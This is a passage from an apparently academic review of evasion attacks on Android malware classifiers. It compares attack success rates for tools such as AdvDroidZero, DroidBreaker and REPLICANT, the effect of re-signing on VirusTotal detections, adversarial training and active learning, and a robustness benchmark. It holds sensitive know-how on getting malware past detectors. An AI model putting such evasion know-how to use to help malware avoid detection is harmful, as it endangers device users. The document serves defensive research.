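The high rates still don't show that an app that evades DREBIN would also evade MaMaDroid, because the attacker built a separate version for each detector. They also aren't directly comparable with EvadeDroid's rates in the table above, because there the target returned only labels and the scores came from a surrogate.

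### Running an attack afresh on other data

An attack that works well against one detector may do much worse against the same type of detector trained on other apps. Scano and colleagues ran AdvDroidZero and DroidBreaker on 100 malicious apps from each of two datasets. Both attacks received the target detector's scores and could query it up to 40 times per app. The rates below include apps that no longer work.

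| Target | AdvDroidZero, older data | AdvDroidZero, newer data | DroidBreaker, older data | DroidBreaker, newer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 84% | 31% | 94% | 96% |
| Sec-SVM | 89% | 33% | 96% | 95% |
| APIGraph | 70% | 30% | 95% | 85% |
| MaMaDroid | 93% | not tested | 100% | not tested |

Against DREBIN, AdvDroidZero's evasion rate was 53 percentage points lower on the newer data than on the older, while DroidBreaker's was two points higher. With 100 apps per test, the 95% Wilson intervals for AdvDroidZero are 76–90% on the older data and 23–41% on the newer, so chance can't explain the drop. DroidBreaker's intervals, 88–97% and 90–98%, overlap almost completely.

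The older dataset has training apps from 2014 to 2017 and test apps from 2018, while the newer one has training apps from 2017 to 2019 and test apps from 2020 to 2022. The newer dataset also requires more antivirus engines to agree before an app counts as malware, and each attack took its benign components from the dataset under test. Because these all changed together, the results don't show which difference hurt AdvDroidZero.

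The age of the malware and the stricter labels are unlikely to explain AdvDroidZero's result on the newer dataset. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, success rates rose when the malware was newer relative to the detector and when the labels were stricter. Both apply here, so AdvDroidZero's rate should have risen. Fewer changes are also an unlikely explanation, since AdvDroidZero modified more than twice as many components on the newer data.

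One possible cause is that AdvDroidZero only adds components, while DroidBreaker can also hide components that make an app look malicious. If the newer detectors give more weight to malicious features, or less to benign ones, adding components alone would evade them less often. Running DroidBreaker without obfuscation on both datasets would test this.

DroidBreaker's results also depend on the number of queries. On the newer data, after ten queries, it evaded DREBIN in 95% of cases but APIGraph in only 66%. Its rate against APIGraph rose to 85% after 40 queries, so comparing the two targets only at that point would miss most of the difference between them.

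The results for the newer dataset exclude MaMaDroid because it detected only 36% of the malware there. The averages for the two datasets therefore cover different detectors, so comparing the datasets one detector at a time is safer.

### Commercial scanners

When Scano and colleagues tested DroidBreaker on VirusTotal, they again ran the attack from scratch. The attack could make ten queries and scored each app by the number of engines that flagged it. This test did not measure whether apps modified to evade DREBIN also evade commercial engines.

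| Version of the app | Engines that flag it, on average |
|---|---|
| Original | 27% (about 19 of 70) |
| Signed again, code unchanged | 22% (about 15 of 70) |
| Modified by DroidBreaker | 13% (about 9 of 70) |

#### What the re-signing control shows

Android installs only apps with a valid digital signature, so an attacker has to re-sign every modified app. Re-signing changes the file's hash and certificate even if the code stays the same. An engine that recognises known malware by its hash or certificate may then miss the app, even though the attacker has done nothing to mislead a classifier.

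Detection fell by 14 percentage points, and the control shows that re-signing alone accounted for 5 of them. DroidBreaker's changes to the app account for at most the other 9. Those 9 points are about 41% of the detections of the re-signed apps, while the full 14 are 52% of the detections of the originals.

The effect of re-signing differed greatly between malware families. For one family, the average number of engines that detected an app fell from 23 to 14 after re-signing and to 8 after modification. For another, it fell from 22 to 21 and then to 15. Compared with the re-signed apps, both families lost 6 detections after modification. Without the re-signed apps as a control, DroidBreaker would seem to have worked about twice as well on the first family, with 15 detections lost compared with 7 for the second.

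Comparing against re-signed apps may not account for every effect unrelated to DroidBreaker's deliberate changes. Re-signing leaves the bytecode file untouched, but taking an app apart and rebuilding it can alter that file slightly. An engine that detects the app by matching the exact file would then miss it. Researchers could measure this effect by also submitting apps rebuilt without any edits.

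On average, 9 engines still flagged each modified app, and the average was at least 6 for every family. By the usual thresholds of two or four engines, a typical modified app would still count as malware in a research dataset.

Bostani and Moonsamy report a higher figure for EvadeDroid, an average evasion rate of 79% against five selected commercial antivirus products. DroidBreaker's result covers about 70 engines, including many that had also missed the original apps, so we can't tell from the two figures which attack is more effective.

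#### VirusTotal and installed products

An engine on VirusTotal may not behave like the product that the same company sells. The engine scans a file that VirusTotal gives it, and the company may use different settings there or leave out some functions. A product on a phone may also query the company's servers, check where the app came from, or monitor the app after installation, so it could catch malware that the VirusTotal engine misses. The VirusTotal engine could also catch malware that the phone product misses if the company sets it to flag more files than it would on customers' phones, where false alarms are more disruptive.

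Whether an app evades a detector also depends on when it is scanned. Verdicts on VirusTotal can take about a year to settle, so engines that miss a newly modified app may flag it later.

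## Does training against evasive apps keep working as malware changes?

The developers of a detector can respond to evasive apps by labelling them as malware and retraining the classifier on data that includes them. This defence, called adversarial training, prepares the classifier for modified versions of malware the developers already have, but the training data still lacks new malware that appears later.

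Researchers usually write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ in Δ(x) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x is a training app's feature vector and y is its label. Δ(x) is the set of vectors that permitted modifications can give the app, L is the training loss, and E is the average over the training apps. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the modified version of the app with the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the classifier to classify that version correctly.

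The DREBIN example from the first section shows both steps. The SVM's loss for a malicious app is max(0, 1 − f(x)). The unmodified malware scores 1.93, so its loss is zero and does not contribute to changes in the weights. The version with two benign features scores −0.12, so its loss is 1.12. If the developers add this version to the training set, the SVM can reduce the loss by moving the weights of those two features towards zero, for example from −1.10 and −0.95 to −0.10 and −0.05, with all other weights unchanged.

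| App | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| The malware with the benign activity and the map address | −0.12 | 1.78 |
| The malware with two other benign features, weighted −1.20 and −0.90 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| A benign messaging app with SEND_SMS, the telephony hardware, the activity and the map address | −0.64 | 1.26 |

The SVM now detects the version it was trained on. It still misses the version with two other benign features, because no training example contained those features. It also flags a benign app that it used to label correctly. The benign apps in real training data would limit such false positives, but detecting evasive malware would still conflict with labeling benign apps correctly.

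Active learning deals with drift instead. At regular intervals, developers select a small number of new apps, have experts label them, and retrain the classifier. Each month, McFadden and colleagues select the 400 apps the classifier is least certain about. For an SVM, these are the apps with scores closest to zero.

Adversarial training and active learning may not replace each other, because adversarial training adds variants of old malware but no new families, while active learning adds new families but few or no versions modified to evade the current classifier. Judging from the selection rule rather than from measurements, active learning may even pass over such versions. If an attacker adds benign features until an app's score is far below zero, the classifier labels it benign with high confidence, so the developers never select it for labelling.

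### Which choices determine the gain

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, used their framework, Rubik, to test systematically how the results of adversarial training depend on the data, features, classifier and training examples. They trained more than 1,000 Android classifiers (linear SVMs, decision trees and neural networks) on two datasets, using the DREBIN and RAMDA feature sets.

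Bostani and colleagues obtained training examples from four attacks. PGD and JSMA change feature vectors without regard to whether a matching app could exist. PGD usually finds vectors that the classifier labels benign with higher confidence. The greedy transplantation attack from 2020 and EvadeDroid produce realisable examples, which correspond to apps an attacker could build. Building each app would take over 200 seconds, so they calculated the effect of each modification on the features instead. That took about one second per example, but training a neural network on greedy examples could still take 15 hours for each pass through the data.

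They measure robust accuracy, the share of attacked malware that the classifier still flags. Because some classifiers resist attacks better than others before any adversarial training, they also calculate a relative gain:

relative gain = (R_h − R_v) / (100 − R_v) × 100

R_h is the robust accuracy of the hardened classifier and R_v is the robust accuracy of the ordinary one, both in percent. If hardening raises robust accuracy from 20% to 60%, the gain is 40 of a possible 80 points, or half. A rise from 70% to 90% is only 20 points, but that is two-thirds of the possible 30.

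#### The classifier and its features

The effect of adversarial training on F1 for unmodified apps depended largely on the type of classifier. With DREBIN's features, training on PGD examples that could change up to 100 features lowered the linear SVM's F1 from 86.1% to 72.6%. With a limit of 50 changes, the neural network's F1 rose slightly, from 88.9% to 89.7%. A linear classifier has only one weight per feature, so adjusting a weight to detect one evasive app affects every other app with that feature, and a later adjustment can undo an earlier one. A neural network can treat a feature differently depending on the app's other features.

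Classifiers often gained more robustness with RAMDA's 379 features than with DREBIN's much larger set. Bostani and colleagues explain that a smaller space has fewer regions for an attacker to exploit, and training examples can cover a larger share of them. Of the 20 neural networks they trained on JSMA examples with different limits, 12 had a relative gain above 50% against the greedy attack with DREBIN's features, and 17 did with RAMDA's. Classifiers trained on the APIGraph dataset also often did better than those trained on the 2020 dataset of Pierazzi and colleagues, probably because APIGraph's malware and benign apps are easier to separate.

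Small changes in the settings sharply changed some results. When Bostani and colleagues raised the limit in PGD training from 50 to 55 features, a decision tree's robust accuracy against the greedy attack fell from 58.1% to 18.8%. At a limit of 60, it rose to 49.2%. A result at a single limit is therefore weak evidence of how well hardening works for decision trees.

#### Realisable examples

Bostani and colleagues found that whether training on realisable examples gives more robustness than training on unrealisable vectors depends on the features and on which attack comes later. Earlier work by Dyrmishi and colleagues had found that realisable examples gave more robustness against realistic attacks, in which the attacker needs a working app. The table shows how much robust accuracy, in percent, the neural network gained from training. Within each pair of rows, the limit on changed features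 is the same for training and attack.

| Features | Training examples | Limit | Gain against the greedy attack | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | JSMA | 50 | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| DREBIN | Greedy attack | 50 | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| DREBIN | JSMA | 80 | 36.3 | 50.9 |
| DREBIN | EvadeDroid | 80 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| RAMDA | JSMA | 90 | 47.8 | 61.0 |
| RAMDA | Greedy attack | 90 | 63.2 | 31.0 |
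| RAMDA | JSMA | 50 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 50 | 86.0 | 84.8 |

With DREBIN's features, training on the greedy attack protected the network against that attack but barely against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA's unrealisable vectors protected it against both. With RAMDA's features, training on EvadeDroid's examples gave the best protection against both attacks. Bostani and colleagues explain these differences by saying that training helps if its examples change the same features as the later attack.

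The advantage of training on realisable examples was more consistent for accuracy on unmodified apps. The linear SVM with DREBIN's features had an F1 of 85.1% after training on greedy examples, compared with 72.6% after training on PGD examples at the same limit. PGD can produce feature vectors that resemble those of benign apps but that no modified malware could have. Training the classifier to label these vectors as malware causes errors without stopping any real attack.

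### Training on a learned attack

McFadden and colleagues compared realisable examples from a white-box version of REPLICANT, which receives the classifier's score after every modification, with examples from the greedy attack, using the same gadgets for both. They ran the comparison on seven classifiers with DREBIN's features. As in their other tests, they built no apps.

The researchers hardened the classifier over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new policy against the current classifier, collected all the evasive versions found during that training, and retrained the classifier with them. The number of new examples fell sharply after five rounds, so they doubled the length of policy training every five rounds. The greedy attack has no training phase, so for the comparison they collected the versions it produced while modifying each app.

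They then attacked the hardened classifiers with both methods, giving the attacker full access to them. The malware came from the two years after the classifiers' training period. The table shows the attack success rates in percent.

| Classifier | REPLICANT examples, attacked by REPLICANT | REPLICANT examples, attacked by greedy | Greedy examples, attacked by REPLICANT | Greedy examples, attacked by greedy |
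|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 9.8 | 10.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Sec-SVM | 8.9 | 9.3 | 48.4 | 49.3 |
| Random forest | 1.9 | 3.7 | 77.4 | 7.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| RAMDA | 16.0 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 19.6 |
| HCC | 18.2 | 51.2 | 25.7 | 46.6 |
| DRMD | 7.6 | 8.8 | 86.4 | 12.2 |
| Mean | 9.9 | 16.3 | 62.4 | 35.6 |

Training on REPLICANT's examples protected classifiers well against both attacks, while training on greedy examples left most of them vulnerable to REPLICANT. Developers need to test with a second attack because a classifier can resist the attack it was trained against and still be vulnerable to another. For example, after the random forest was trained on greedy examples, the greedy attack evaded it in only 7.8% of cases, but REPLICANT evaded it in 77.4%.

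McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the examples. The greedy attack always makes the same choices for a given app and classifier, so it reuses a small group of gadgets. During training, a policy tries many combinations, including poor ones, and so produces many versions of each app. The two methods may also have produced different numbers of examples, so part of the difference could come from quantity rather than variety.

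HCC did worse than the means suggest. Even after it was trained on REPLICANT's examples, the greedy attack evaded it in 51.2% of cases, slightly more than after it was trained on greedy examples.

The results for the linear SVM partly contradict Bostani and colleagues, who advise against adversarial training for linear models unless the examples change few features or have low confidence. Training on greedy examples failed to protect the SVM, but training on REPLICANT's examples reduced the attack success rate to about 10%. Their warning about accuracy is better supported. In the first month after training, using REPLICANT's examples lowered F1 from 81.7% to 73.7% for the SVM and from 78.7% to 60.8% for Sec-SVM. Average F1 across all seven classifiers fell from 80.4% to 74.8% with REPLICANT's examples and to 77.3% with greedy examples.

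Over three years, however, average F1 was slightly higher with hardening (29.5%) than without (26.7%). McFadden and colleagues think the extra variants help classifiers recognise later malware. Hardened classifiers may instead just flag more apps, which can raise F1 when a classifier misses most later malware, even if it causes more false alarms. The false-positive rates for each year would show which explanation is right.

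### When the attacker gets new gadgets

In these tests, the attacker and the defender had the same gadgets. A real attacker can keep extracting gadgets from newly released benign apps, and the defender may not have those gadgets when training. McFadden and colleagues call this growth in the attacker's capabilities "capability drift".

To simulate it, they hardened the classifiers with half of the gadgets. They then attacked the classifiers six times, starting with the same half and adding another 10% of the full set each time. The table gives REPLICANT's mean success rate with half of the gadgets and with all of them.

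| Training examples | Attacker has the defender's half | Attacker has all gadgets |
|---|---|---|
| From REPLICANT | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| From the greedy attack | 49.5% | 96.1% |

REPLICANT's examples kept an advantage at every stage, but it had shrunk to less than 5 percentage points by the end. The earlier test helps explain this loss. In that test, an attacker with all the gadgets succeeded in 9.9% of cases against a defender trained with all of them, but in 91.3% against a defender trained with half. Most of the protection therefore depended on the defender having the attacker's gadgets in advance.

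The malware in the second row of the DREBIN example evaded detection in the same way. The experiment can't show how quickly protection would fade in practice, because the added gadgets came from an existing collection, not from apps released after training. A new gadget helps the attacker only if it adds features that the classifier treats as benign and that training didn't cover.

### Updating for drift and evasion together

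McFadden and colleagues also tested whether active learning could keep a hardened classifier up to date. They compared five ways of maintaining the same seven classifiers from 2022 to 2024:

- No update: the classifier stays as it was after its training period.
- Active learning: the developers add 400 newly labelled apps each month.
- Adversarial training: the developers harden the classifier once and then leave it unchanged.
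- Both in sequence: the developers harden the classifier once and then use ordinary active learning.
- Combined updates: each month, the developers also run one round of adversarial training on the malware collected that month, and add the evasive versions to the update.

The table gives the AUT, the average over successive test periods, for F1 and for attack success.

| Maintenance | F1 | ASR, white-box attacker | ASR, label-only attacker |
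|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Both in sequence | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Combined updates | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled F1 but hardly affected the attacks. Adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks in this test, but the classifier still missed much of the later, unmodified malware. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't count those misses.

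When active learning followed adversarial training, the white-box success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%, probably because the monthly updates contain ordinary apps but no evasive versions. In the DREBIN example, new benign apps with the activity would push its weight back below zero, and adding that activity to malware would work again. Combined updates avoid this by including new evasive versions every month. They kept almost all of the F1 gained from active learning and required no additional labels, but they need more computation.

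The near-zero success rates apply only to attackers with fixed policies. McFadden and colleagues trained each policy in the classifier's original training period and did not let it learn from later updates. A real attacker whose apps stopped getting through could train a new policy against the updated classifier.

The earlier hardening test suggests that relearning helps the attacker. In that test, an attacker with full access to the hardened classifier succeeded in 9.9% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the fixed policy against classifiers hardened in the same way. The two tests cover different periods, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of relearning exactly. McFadden and colleagues have not reported a comparable result for combined updates. The 0.6% result therefore shows that these updates preserve protection against an old attack, but not that they would withstand an attacker who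 adapts each month.

The attacker's gadget collection also did not grow in the test of combined updates. Monthly adversarial training with an old collection would produce new malware variants, but they would all use benign code the defender already knew. Protection fell sharply in the capability test, so the defender would probably have to update the gadgets as well as the malware.

The monthly updates reduced the effect of drift but did not remove it. Even the best-maintained classifiers had an average F1 of about 50%, compared with 80.4% for the unhardened classifiers in their first month.

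### Separate scores for attacks and drift

A benchmark can show such trade-offs by scoring robustness and ageing separately. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a European research network, does this in its Robust Android Malware Detection benchmark, which it used for a competition in 2025. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the benchmark in *DeepTrust*, along with their detector, which won the competition's feature-space track.

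Developers train on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, nine-tenths of them benign. The test apps date from 2020 to 2022, so even the attack tests use malware newer than the training data. The benchmark has three tracks:

- **Feature-space attacks:** an attacker who knows DREBIN's features and sees the detector's scores changes up to 25, 50 or 100 features. The detector that still flags the most malware after 100 changes wins.
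- **Problem-space attacks:** an attacker who sees only the scores modifies real APKs, with a limit of 100 changes.
- **Drift:** the detector classifies four successive sets of 25,000 unmodified apps, and the highest AUT of F1 wins.

In both attack tracks, a detector qualifies only if it flags at most 1% of benign apps. Without this limit, a detector could look robust by flagging nearly every app.

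DeepTrust uses two neural networks in sequence. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained the first on evasive vectors with up to 100 changed features, and the second less intensively. DeepTrust flags any app that the first network classifies as malware with high confidence, and passes the rest to the second network. If the second network doesn't flag an app either, an additional check determines whether to accept its benign verdict or return to the first network with a lower threshold. The final score always comes from just one of the networks, so it can jump when a modification changes which network supplies it. These jumps make it harder for an attacker to make an app more evasive step by step.

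The table shows the share of malware detected in the attack tracks and the AUT of F1 in the drift track. C-PCT is a neural network that its developers update in stages while trying to preserve its earlier correct predictions.

| Detector | No attack | 25 features changed | 100 features changed | Modified APKs | AUT of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% | 0.78 |
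| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.77 |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.62 |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.79 |

DREBIN held up best over time but detected almost nothing after an attack, while C-PCT held up worst of these four but came second against modified APKs. Combining the results into one score would obscure these differences. DeepTrust was close to DREBIN on drift and ahead of the others under attack, so adversarial training doesn't have to make a detector degrade much faster over time. But the benchmark tests attacks and drift separately, so it doesn't show how robustness changes from one year to the next or after an update.

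In the feature-space track, DeepTrust detected 3.7 times as much malware as Sec-SVM after 100 changes, but it still missed four-fifths of the malware.

DeepTrust lost less than one percentage point against modified APKs. That result comes from the team's own evaluation, since DeepTrust was not an official entrant in that track. Evasive APKs may still exist, because the attack is a genetic algorithm guided by the detector's score, which is the kind of search DeepTrust is designed to disrupt. An attacker who knew how the two networks are combined could target each one separately, and neither track tests this.

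The modified APKs are real apps, but the evidence that they work is limited. The attack keeps only modifications that a tool can apply without corrupting the APK or causing a build error. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues conclude that the apps are functional, but this check matches the weakest of the functionality tests described earlier.

A separate experiment gives some evidence that the sequence itself helps. With 25 changed features, one adversarially trained network detected 31.4% of the malware. Putting it in sequence with an ordinary network raised this to 40.1%, while averaging the two networks' scores lowered it to 21.3%. With 100 changes, the sequence added less than one percentage point. The sequence also flagged more benign apps (1.7% versus 1.1% for the single network), so part of its advantage may come from flagging more apps overall.

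### Attacking a detector after each update

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a detector after each monthly update. Their study concerns Windows, so it can't show how Android detectors would behave, but it tests the step that McFadden and colleagues left out. The detector, AdvDA, learns features that look similar in old and new programs, so it can adapt with few new labels. Each month for five months in 2024, Li and colleagues gave it 500 newly labelled programs and tested it on the following month's malware.

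AdvDA converts each program into an image before classifying it. One attack, PGD, uses full knowledge of the model to make small changes to the pixels, without building a program. The other, MalGuise, uses only the detector's scores and modifies real Windows programs by redirecting function calls through added code. Without a defence, PGD succeeded in every case and MalGuise in 13% of cases.

Training on PGD examples reduced PGD's success rate to as low as 3.2%, but only if the training changes were about as large as those in the attack. At a false-positive rate of 2%, PGD succeeded against the best of these defences in about 70% of cases when the training changes were a quarter as large as the attacker's, and in 9% when they were the same size. As in the gadget experiment, protection declined when the attacker could do more than the defender had prepared for.

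Training on programs modified by MalGuise reduced its average success rate from 13% to 5%. Li and colleagues used modified versions of only the newest month's malware for this, and the detection rate on unmodified malware fell by at most 4 points. Adding modified versions of the older malware reduced the success rate further, to 3%, but lowered the detection rate by 32 to 44 points and increased the total time for each update from 0.76 to 18.4 hours.

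Training detectors on examples from one attack did not reliably protect them against the other. PGD still succeeded in every case against detectors trained on MalGuise examples, and training on PGD examples did not consistently reduce MalGuise's success. Li and colleagues point out that PGD changes the whole image slightly, while MalGuise changes a few parts of it.

MalGuise searches for new modifications to each program while querying the updated detector, so its low success rate is better evidence of resistance to a new attack than a result for a fixed policy. But the undefended detector had already stopped 87% of these attacks. Li and colleagues also counted only malware that all nine versions of the detector recognised, between 54 and 541 programs per test, so the rates may understate how often attacks succeed with malware closer to the decision boundary.
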